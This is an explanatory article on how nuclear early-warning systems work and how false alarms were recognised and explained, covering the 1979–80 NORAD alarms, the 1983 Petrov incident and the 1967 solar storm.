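# Telling malfunction, spoofing and real attack apart in nuclear warning data

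## How does a nuclear warning reach those who decide, and what can make it wrong?

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that warns a country's leaders of a missile attack before the warheads land. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War. Russia inherited the Soviet system, and China is now building its own. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), by the National Security Archive, a publisher of declassified US documents, describes how the American system developed. Radars gave about 15 minutes' warning by the early 1960s, and infrared satellites later extended that to 25 to 30 minutes. In 1972 NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command responsible for warning, began linking the sensors through computers at its headquarters in Colorado.

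NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risk, describes the US policy of "launch under attack" as the option to fire land-based missiles after Russian missiles have taken off but before they destroy their targets about thirty minutes later. Nobody can cancel such an order afterwards, so the people on watch have to catch a false alarm (a warning of attack when no attack is under way, whatever the cause) within that half hour.

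### From the sensor to the president

The fullest public account of the warning chain is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators on a run of false alarms. The senators expected satellites to detect an attack first, using infrared detectors that pick up the heat of a burning rocket motor. The system would compare this heat signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Within minutes, the Pave Paws radars would detect any missiles coming from submarines off the east or west coast. Several minutes later, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would detect the intercontinental missiles.

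The data went to NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's investigative office, the GAO, describes two sets of computers there. The communications computers took in the messages, converted their formats and routed them onward, and the other set turned them into warning displays. The GAO rated the communications computers the most critical part of the system because every message passed through them. NORAD then sent its results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland.

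The satellites and Pave Paws also fed all four posts directly. The remaining sensors, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD. So a duty officer at SAC could check NORAD's picture of a submarine attack against the raw feed, but could not check the radar confirmation of an intercontinental attack this way.

The most detailed public estimate of the timing is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a scholar of nuclear command who had served as a missile launch officer. It assumes a Russian launch from land and sets out the following sequence.

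| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the plume and relays the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report their initial confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, SAC's successor, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
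| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses, and the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

These are one expert's figures, not measurements. In this sequence, only satellite data is available when the president learns of the attack and may already be hearing about ways to respond. Blair puts the rocket burn at four to seven minutes, so the plume goes out before the radars find anything, and for several minutes neither kind of sensor provides new evidence. NTI calculates that launching takes about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, which leaves at most 28 or 18 of the thirty minutes for detection, assessment and the president's decision together.

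Missiles launched from submarines leave less time for warning. Hart and Goldwater said only that their flight time could be less than the thirty minutes of an intercontinental missile, and warned that they could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early on. According to the National Security Archive, the 474N radars, which the United States used in the 1960s to detect submarine launches off its coasts, gave three to seven minutes of warning. Satellites add some time, but the first confidence report in Blair's sequence alone takes four minutes, and a missile launched close to shore could land before the rest of the sequence was complete. Blair also thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected.

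### Three conference calls

In 1980, the four command posts evaluated doubtful readings together in up to three conference calls, each involving more senior people than the last. The most common was the missile display conference, which duty officers convened to evaluate detections. They also convened it routinely when someone repositioned a sensor, because this might cause odd readings. The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America.

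If he thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference. This brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order early steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president and all other senior personnel, but Hart and Goldwater recorded that nobody had ever convened one.

The protective steps are themselves risky because the other side may detect them. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked after the 1980 alarms whether Soviet duty officers who saw signs of an American alert might set off a chain reaction. An unnamed US defence official would not rule it out.

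### Different physics, one picture

The main safeguard against a wrong reading is dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensor types relying on different physics should confirm an attack. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect radio waves reflected from solid objects. Sunlight on high cloud can look like the heat of a rocket motor to a satellite, but a radar would find no object to track. If a harmless object produces a radar echo, the satellite would detect no burning motor.

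The rule has two weaknesses. First, radar data arrive late or, for a close submarine launch, perhaps barely at all. Second, heat and radar data are independent at the sensors but pass through the same computers, and a fault beyond the point where they meet can put missiles on a screen that neither sensor reported. Agreement between the satellite and radar lines on a NORAD display was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two feeds that had never shared a processor.

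Sensor fusion combines several sensors' data into one picture or one score. It is hard to decide which detections belong to the same object. Several uncoordinated radars may report twelve missiles when they are all tracking one from different angles, as an unnamed Pentagon official explained in Fox News' *New missile defense tech destroys incoming nukes faster*. The warning network also duplicates messages. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes obtained in redacted form. The network it describes sends each sensor report down a fast line and a slower, hardier one, and the receiving computer has to delete the second copy. The computer inflates the raid if it deletes too little and could drop a real missile if it deletes too much.

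Fusing sensor readings into a single score also hides which sensor disagreed, and that disagreement may be the best clue to a fault.

Two satellites viewing the same plume from different angles do not satisfy the rule either. The 2011 instruction calls for this "stereo" coverage in regional missile warning because it locates the missile more accurately. But both satellites still measure heat, so anything that resembles a plume in one satellite's data may also resemble one in the other's.

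### The systems of 2025 and 2026

The American network keeps the 1980 design with newer parts. The 2011 instruction, which later orders may have replaced, lists large radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. The main system in space is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose satellites can scan wide areas and fix on one spot at the same time, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. The predecessor of SBIRS, the Defense Support Program, ended in September 2026, when the Space Force retired the last two satellites of a line that began in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*).

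The replacement for SBIRS is late. *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025) reported one delay, and at the start of October 2026 the Space Force was still preparing to field the new generation. It had planned three satellites over the mid-latitudes and two over the north pole. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*, the service requested no money for the polar pair, arguing that satellites in lower orbits will cover the region, and a House committee voted to restore $415 million. Hayes supposes that AI applications now supplement the system, though the instruction he analyses does not show this.

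Russia's early-warning satellite coverage is weaker. According to *Early warning*, a reference page on the Russian network, Russia needs four satellites to cover the likely launch areas continuously and ten to detect launches reliably. Orbital data suggest that by the end of 2025 only one of the current Tundra satellites may still have been working, down from three that March. Russia's radar network is much larger, with several stations in operation and others under construction. If the satellite count is right, a Russian commander could well first learn of an attack from radar, with less time to respond and no heat signature to compare with the radar data.

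China's system is known mainly through American estimates. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably corroborate the alert. The department thinks China is working towards being able to launch its own missiles before incoming ones land, which would put its officers under the same time pressure as American officers.

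### Why harmless events keep getting through

Every sensor of this kind needs a threshold, a level of signal above which the system reports an event. A lower threshold catches more dim or unusual launches but also reports many more things that are not missiles. In an invented example, a satellite system makes ten million checks of the Earth's surface a day, and harmless scenes cross the threshold once in a million checks, so watch officers get ten false detections a day. Raising the threshold until that happens once in a hundred million checks would reduce this to one every ten days, but the system might then miss some real missiles.

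Hart and Goldwater called the balance a continuing problem, and the United States had not solved it three decades later. The 2011 instruction lists aurora and solar glare among the sources of background noise. It allows operators to adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but states that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. Regional commanders facing short-range missiles have very little time to get troops under cover, so they accept more false reports in return for speed. Strategic warning, which might lead to nuclear use, is supposed to be "unambiguous". Hayes points out that the same satellites and ground station serve both, and he regards the demand for unambiguous information as close to delusional. His criticism has some merit, since the instruction itself provides for false reports, double reports and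 misidentified missiles. The instruction also allows a safeguard to be loosened in a crisis. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one.

### Four explanations, and their mixtures

An odd reading at a warning centre can be a natural trigger, a malfunction, spoofing or an attack.

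A natural trigger is a real physical event that a working sensor reports as a missile. In 1960 a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack, which its operators quickly recognised as false. The setting sun could also set off false alarms in Soviet satellites, and Hendrickx, in *EKS*, blames it for the one in September 1983.

A malfunction is an unintended failure of hardware, software, procedure or staff, such as the faulty chip that in June 1980 put 2s in missile counts that should have been zero. Test data that accidentally appears on live displays also counts, even if every machine works properly.

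Spoofing means deliberately feeding false data to a sensor, link or computer, so that it reports something that is not there or hides something that is. In satellite navigation, for example, a spoofer sends a receiver counterfeit signals, and the receiver computes a wrong position. The Department of Defense expects China to put navigation spoofers in orbit. Jamming instead blinds a sensor or a link, as with the ground-based lasers that China has deployed against satellites. It leaves a gap in the data, whereas spoofed data may look complete.

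An attack should produce the sequence that Hart and Goldwater laid out, in which satellites detect heat and radars then track missiles in the right places at the right times. A real missile launched for a harmless purpose is hard to place among the four. When China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, it told the United States beforehand, which left American officers with less to guess, but it did not tell Japan.

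The explanations can also occur together, which makes it dangerous to dismiss a warning quickly. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the erroneous data of June 1980 so well could have dealt with a real attack immediately afterwards, but left the question open. An attacker could try to create such a situation by feeding in obviously false data until the watch officers distrust their screens, or by replaying old recordings of quiet periods as live data during an attack. Coincidence can also make a false alert look real. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan worried that a false alert might coincide with a Soviet missile test, so that real launches would appear alongside the false ones.

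### Two questions with different clocks

Officers can dismiss a warning once they have good grounds for thinking that no attack is under way, even with no idea whether the moon, a faulty chip or an intruder caused it. Attribution is the separate task of choosing among the remaining explanations, first to establish what caused the reading and then, if it was deliberate, who was behind it. In June 1980 the command posts rejected the data within minutes, but the search for the cause went on long afterwards. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the suspect circuit had not failed again in tests.

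The two jobs also need the same people and machines. Hart and Goldwater worried that staff searching for the source of stray data might undermine the warning system. For example, NORAD had rerun its system on 6 June to reproduce the error. The error recurred, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again.

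## How were the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 recognised, and how were they explained?

The United States had six well-documented false alarms within about eight months, the last on 6 June 1980. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America but only four threat assessment conferences, on 3 October and 9 November 1979 and on 15 March and 3 June 1980. Real objects in flight set off the October and March alarms. The alarms of 9 November and 3 June began inside NORAD's own computers, as did two smaller ones on 28 May and 6 June 1980. The best-known Soviet case followed in September 1983.

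### Real objects, wrongly read

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom described the call to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). He had listened to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

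Odom thought that under the rules the duty officer should have escalated to a conference code-named NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. He could wait because the predicted target was open sea. If it had been a city or a command post, he would have learned too late whether the attack was real.

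The National Security Archive identifies the radar as the one at Mount Hebo in Oregon. According to Hart and Goldwater, it had tracked a real object, a rocket body in a low orbit and close to falling back to Earth. Odom mentioned a similar case from a few weeks earlier, when another warning radar, PARCS, reported a track with high confidence and the object turned out to be decaying space debris. "High confidence" on these calls seems to have meant that the equipment was working properly, but a listener could easily mistake it for a judgement that an attack was under way.

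This explanation is one of the better supported, because NORAD kept a catalogue of everything in orbit and predicted when each object would come down, so its staff could compare a suspicious track with a list made beforehand. It is unclear how long they took to find the cause. Odom's memo gives no cause for the October alarm, and the senators gave one a year later without saying when it had been found.

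The March alarm began when the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time (most records use the date 15 March). Such launches were routine, but one of these missiles had an odd "threat fan", which the GAO explains as the range of impact points that a missile's direction and trajectory allow. This fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

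Odom (1980) reports in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later the threat assessment conference opened and the president's airborne command post, an aircraft from which he could direct a war, began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, once NORAD could place the impacts in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but he considered it prudent from what he heard on the line.

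In this case the impact points both ended the alarm and explained it, since they showed that North America was safe and that the Soviet Union was firing at its own territory. The records differ on some details, however. Hart and Goldwater counted four missiles, while Odom wrote of "both". The GAO blamed the Mount Hebo radar for the March alert, apparently by mistake, because its own list of incidents gives that radar as the source of the October one.

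*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) reports that the Soviet Union carried out 50 to 60 test launches a year. Duty officers dismissed most of them quickly because the tracks pointed away from the United States. A few lasted long enough, or looked strange enough, for SAC to alert its crews.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon simultaneously showed a Soviet attack of about 1,400 missiles (the figure in the National Security Archive's later update on these alarms). The display came from attack-simulation software that NORAD was using to test its new 427M computers. It looked real because the simulated attack had been designed to be plausible. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the display had the signatures of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based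 missiles.

Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert. Brown told Carter at the time that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for the nuclear forces. Brown's account is probably more accurate. Although he had an obvious interest in playing the event down, he was writing in secret to a president who could check his claims, and he listed the launch of the fighters and the command aircraft among the mistakes.

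Brown's explanation reached the White House attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was spurious, but officers at SAC and the Pentagon found anomalies within sixty seconds because some sensors also reported directly to them. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches to match NORAD's display, and the radars detected no submarine-launched missiles, though the display showed more than 200 approaching. The threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

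Other accounts give a longer time. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data stayed live for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The National Security Archive also gives eight minutes, though its headline is evidently missing a "no" and reads as if NORAD had confirmed an attack. Brown may have measured the time to the conference's judgement, and the other accounts the time to NORAD's formal report. Either figure would leave time to respond to intercontinental missiles, but perhaps not to missiles from a submarine close to shore.

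It was clear early on that the screens had shown test data, but it was harder to explain how the data had crossed into the live system. Pentagon briefers told the press that a NORAD staff member had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. A review board, modelled on those for aircraft accidents, spent four months on the question and ran its last test on 14 February 1980.

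Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the board had been unable to replicate exactly how a device called the Message Generator Recorder had failed. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, and wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition whatever the cause.

Those safeguards were already in doubt. Brown had told Carter in November that a recurrence was impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. But test data passed as real again on 5 and 6 March 1980, about a week before Hartinger's letter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) documents both incidents. On 5 March, during trials of a new Pave Paws radar that was not yet in service, the computer matched a simulated target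 to a real one. On 6 March, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia sent test data out as live.

Two memos written on 7 March give different causes for the wrong switch setting. The Joint Chiefs' draft attributes it to a mistake by the operator in Australia. Under Secretary William Perry's memo attributes it to an error at Buckley, in Colorado, which caused Australia to receive a wrong order. The event was simple and had happened only the day before, with a general supervising and everyone on an open telephone line.

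Officers recognised both errors at once. All users had received 72 hours' notice of the 6 March test, and override lights and a voice link were in place, so a testing mistake was the obvious explanation when missiles appeared. In November the staff had lacked that advantage and had to work out from the sensors that the attack was not real.

NORAD had seen the risk of testing on a live system. When Hart asked why it ran tests this way, its officers told him they had recommended a separate computer, but the request had failed for "lack of funds".

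### The chip that wrote 2s

The alarms of May and June 1980 came from a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts so that they could check that their lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A small computer called a multiplexer prepared it for transmission. When the multiplexer malfunctioned, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random and sent different numbers to different command posts.

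The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command center in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. According to *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's first report to Carter on these alarms, officers immediately recognised an anomaly and took no alert action. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the fault when it recurred six days later.

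At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number increased, and it soon reached 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. Even so, less than two minutes after the first display, SAC's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. His instructions at the time required this on any indication of an attack.

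The display cleared, but six minutes after the start it showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles. The duty officer there opened a missile display conference, and shortly afterwards the count changed to 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly already landed.

Air Force personnel told the senators' investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons:

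1. No sensor had detected any missiles.
2. The numbers did not follow any logical pattern or sequence that a missile launch would produce.
3. The command posts were receiving significantly different indications.

The first observation was the strongest evidence against an attack and the only one of the three that would have helped in November, when a realistic attack appeared on several command posts' screens at once. The third also hinted at the cause, because if NORAD had a single picture of the threat and its customers received several different ones, the error had probably entered while the messages were being prepared or sent.

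NORAD could not confirm this, because the warning data reached its own screens without passing through the multiplexer. Its officers could truthfully tell SAC that they saw no missiles, but they could not see what NORAD was sending. To the officers at SAC, NORAD's clear display and their own alarming one seemed to come from the same source.

The alert continued long after all the command posts were convinced that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater wrote was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered further automatic responses. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. The president's command aircraft taxied into position and stopped there. The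 conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood down a minute later.

NORAD installed a "software trap" to catch the error, then reran its computers in the configuration of 3 June to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 and the display in Maryland showed 2,020. The trap did not stop the false data, and SAC alerted its crews again.

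The assessment was faster this time. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), NORAD's chronology, shows that a missile display conference opened two minutes after the first display and ended two minutes later. False indications kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the start.

The GAO lists 6 June among the threat assessment conferences, almost certainly by mistake. Hart and Goldwater leave the date off their list, and NORAD's chronology records only the lower-level conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, describes the incident as "contained below" a threat assessment conference.

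### How firm was the diagnosis?

Officials became more certain over the summer that a chip was at fault, though the evidence for this did not improve much. A fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June described the cause as "as yet undetermined", and Brzezinski (1980) forwarded it to the Pentagon with two questions from the president. After the recurrence on 6 June, Brown reported that investigators had isolated the fault to the multiplexer, but he still allowed that either hardware or software could have failed. The Pentagon's third progress report, *False Missile Alerts* (Department of Defense, 1980), followed on 14 June. By then, according to the National Security Archive, a task force had identified a "suspect integrated circuit" as the most likely cause but was not entirely sure. In July, NORAD's chronology gave a bad chip as the cause, without qualification.

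Brown stated in July that the suspected circuit would not fail again under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the statement. Texas Instruments, Ford Aerospace, a private laboratory in Boulder and the Air Force Academy all examined tarnish on the chip or its pins and ruled it out as the cause of the failure. Ford Aerospace still concluded that the chip, a type 74175, had caused the June events, although the investigators had not shown what was wrong with it.

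Brown's statement seems to contradict Hart and Goldwater, who wrote that on 6 June "the mistake was reproduced". The National Security Archive suggests that later attempts to reproduce it may have failed. The two statements may also describe different tests, since the whole system was running in its earlier configuration when the error came back on 6 June, whereas Brown was writing about one circuit.

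If so, the word "reproduced" overstates the evidence against the chip. The recurrence shows only that the fault lay somewhere in that configuration, which contained many other parts. It is also unclear whether the engineers caused the recurrence. The fault had already appeared twice in a week without their intervention, and it might have returned on 6 June whatever they did. In his report to Carter the next day, Brown described it only as a similar error that the software trap had missed.

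Random 2s among zeros can produce 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020, but not the 9,000 of 28 May or the 6 of 6 June. If the message used ordinary binary coding, one wrong bit would turn a 0 into a 2, while a 6 would need two wrong bits and a 9 would need two others. The chip could have failed in more than one way, or somebody could have misread or misreported a display.

A fault in or near the multiplexer is still a reasonable explanation. According to NORAD's chronology, all three alarms occurred with the same computer configuration, produced different indications at different command posts, and showed sudden large counts. These features fit an intermittent fault in the equipment that prepared outgoing messages, but they are not enough to trace it to one chip.

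Explanations also depend on how far back one looks for a cause. The Pentagon blamed "faulty message design" as well as the 46-cent chip. The GAO pointed to insufficient software checks on outgoing warnings. Chip failures are common, and this one could alarm SAC only because NORAD had chosen to check the line routinely with a message that one wrong digit could turn into a warning of attack.

### What NORAD changed

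Most of the repairs did not depend on knowing whether the chip was at fault. NORAD moved to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which avoided the suspect multiplexer. It then added programs that traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input. A new display in its command post showed what it was transmitting to the other command posts. The line check now used a separate format without missile counts, and an alarm sounded at NORAD if a message reporting an attack went out.

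NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way of detecting corrupted messages. The sender calculates a short code from the contents of a message and transmits the two together. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that something changed in transit. This would catch a stray 2 that entered after the sender calculated the code, but it would not have caught the simulated attack of November 1979, because the system would have calculated a valid code for the simulated missiles.

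To fix that problem, NORAD got the separate test site it had previously been refused. The site was physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain, cost $16 million and began limited operation on 29 September 1980. The GAO concluded in 1981 that this type of false alert should not recur, because tests would no longer run on the live system.

Other changes helped officers to reject a false warning sooner. A permanently open secure telephone line now connected the command posts. Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the line would allow them to override false computer warnings more promptly. New instructions also required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews.

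Five years later, the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) attributed the earlier alarms to a faulty chip and lax test procedures. It also found that false events had not stopped and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. It is difficult to say whether false events had become rarer, because NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980. Its spokesmen could only tell the senators that such data might occur two or three times a year.

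### Which night did Brzezinski's telephone ring?

Even the date of the most famous episode is uncertain. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, retold the story in his memoirs as he had heard it from Brzezinski. In that account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

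In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the episode Gates describes to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and in the Archive's later update Odom says of the 3 June conference, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The number 2,200 also contains only 2s and zeros, like most of the false counts that June, though 250 does not. Gates was writing down someone else's memory years later, and details from more than one night may have been mixed together.

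### Sunlight over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The satellite system reported the launch of one American intercontinental missile, then another, and eventually five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the center, which validated satellite warnings before they went to the main early-warning command post.

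Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed what the satellite had probably seen. The Soviet Union's nine Oko satellites, in long elliptical orbits, took turns watching the American missile fields. That night Cosmos 1382 was on watch, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there it viewed the United States at a grazing angle, across the edge of the Earth.

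The designers had chosen that angle to avoid false alarms. Infrared light from the ground travelled a long way through the atmosphere to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of it. This dimmed the background of reflected sunlight, so a missile's hot exhaust would stand out.

High clouds could defeat this protection against reflected sunlight because light reflected from them passes through much less air. When the alarm sounded, the sun was also directly behind Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, as seen from the satellite. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but in this alignment, which occurs near the autumn equinox, they could act as mirrors and reflect it straight at the satellite. As different clouds reflected the light one after another, the computer would have counted several launches.

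The geometry is solid because anyone with the orbital data can check where the satellite and the sun were, but the presence of high clouds is less certain. Forden and colleagues called their explanation a "guess" and wrote "if there were indeed high clouds". They found some support in the fact that, from the following year, the Soviet Union apparently used a satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. A mirror-like reflection that dazzles one satellite will miss the other, though this arrangement was still not dual phenomenology.

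Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he expected an American first strike to be massive, and "nobody starts a war with just five missiles". This reasoning resembles the second observation of 3 June, that the numbers did not look like a real attack, and it depends on having the right idea of how an enemy would begin a war. In later interviews Petrov also said that he did not fully trust the new system, which had entered service that year, and that the ground radars had found nothing. But the radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, against perhaps 30 from the satellites, so they would also have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour of a real attack.

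According to Petrov, the computer gave the warning its "highest" reliability rating. If the reconstruction is right, the satellite had detected real infrared light strong enough to be mistaken for a missile's exhaust, so a high rating is not surprising. Like NORAD's "high confidence" in October 1979, the rating did not rule out a real signal from a harmless source.

The account of events inside the bunker, including Petrov's reasoning and the pressure he was under, comes largely from his own testimony, which became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Forden and colleagues inferred from his testimony that the warning might have gone to the General Staff automatically, since officers there seemed to be calling him for more information.

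Petrov was also an interested party. Investigators questioned his conduct afterwards, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat to avoid admitting that flawed hardware had been rushed into service. He said he was eventually reprimanded for failing to keep the logbook during the alarm. A completed log would have given historians a timed record, written during the alarm, to compare with his memories.

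The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes beyond the evidence in stating that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles in retaliation. Forden and colleagues called the incident "all but disastrous", but also wrote that it was unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time. Petrov did not control any missiles, but he could have validated a false warning and sent it to his superiors. They would then have had to decide whether to believe five launches that, for the first quarter of an hour, only a new satellite system had reported.

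### The seven alarms compared

The times to find a cause run from each alarm to the first report that named one.

| Alarm | What the displays showed | What was done | Grounds for doubt | Time to dismiss | Time to find the cause | Certainty of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | One submarine missile heading for the sea off Oregon | Threat assessment conference | No second radar confirmed it; the impact time was passing | Minutes | Not recorded | High: a decaying rocket body |
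| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Threat assessment conference; ten fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Under six minutes (Brown) or eight (Air Force Historical Foundation) | Test data identified early; mode of failure still unknown after four months | High for the test data, low for how it reached live screens |
| 15 March 1980 | Real Soviet launches, one with a threat fan reaching North America | Threat assessment conference; SAC changed its readiness; the president's command aircraft began to roll | Impact points in Kamchatka | Five minutes | The same five minutes | High: a training launch |
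| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles at SAC, 9,000 in Maryland | No alert; technical investigation | Display lasted six seconds | Seconds | 10 days to the multiplexer, 17 to a suspect chip | Moderate |
| 3 June 1980 | 2, 200 and 2,020 missiles at SAC; 200 and 220 at the Pentagon | Bomber crews started engines; threat assessment conference; Pacific command aircraft took off | Silent sensors, illogical numbers, different displays at different posts | Minutes to disbelieve, 32 to close the conference | 4 days to the multiplexer, 11 to a suspect chip | Moderate: the chip would not fail again under test |
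| 6 June 1980 | 2,000 missiles at SAC, 6 at the Pentagon, 2,020 in Maryland | Bomber crews started engines; missile display conference | Silent sensors; the same error three days before | About 4 minutes, 17 for SAC to stand down | 1 day to the multiplexer, 8 to a suspect chip | Moderate, as for 3 June |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American intercontinental missiles | Petrov did not validate the warning | Too few missiles for a first strike; a new system | Minutes, by Petrov's account | Date of any Soviet finding unclear; reconstruction published in 2000 | Good for the geometry, unconfirmed for the clouds |

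## When has a fault been taken for hostile action, or the cause stayed in dispute?

Investigators traced none of the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 to deliberate interference. In 1967, however, American commanders did suspect interference when their northern warning radars all seemed to fail at the same time. On 22 September 1979, a US satellite recorded a flash that looked like a secret nuclear test, and scientists have never agreed on what it was.

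### A solar storm mistaken for jamming

On 23 May 1967, heavy radio interference hit all three BMEWS radar sites, in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, several of whom had been Air Force weather officers, gives the fullest account. They write that commanders took the interference for jamming, and that full-scale jamming of warning radars then counted as a potential act of war. War in the Middle East was two weeks away. NORAD had accepted a major upgrade of the radars only eight days earlier, so a malfunction would have been a reasonable guess too.

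According to Earth magazine's *Benchmarks*, at least a few bomber crews ran to their planes, and some may have reached the runway, though no detailed accounts from the bases exist. No bombers took off. If they had, it might have been hard to call them back, because the storm was also disrupting long-range radio and the crews had orders to complete their mission unless someone clearly recalled them.

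A small forecasting office inside Cheyenne Mountain supplied the other explanation. The Air Force's weather service had made regular solar forecasts since 1964, and the office had opened in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. According to the American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war*, observatories in New Mexico and Colorado detected a flare visible to the naked eye that day, and a radio observatory in Massachusetts reported unprecedented radio emission from the sun. The forecasters used such reports to persuade senior officers at NORAD that the sun was the likely cause.

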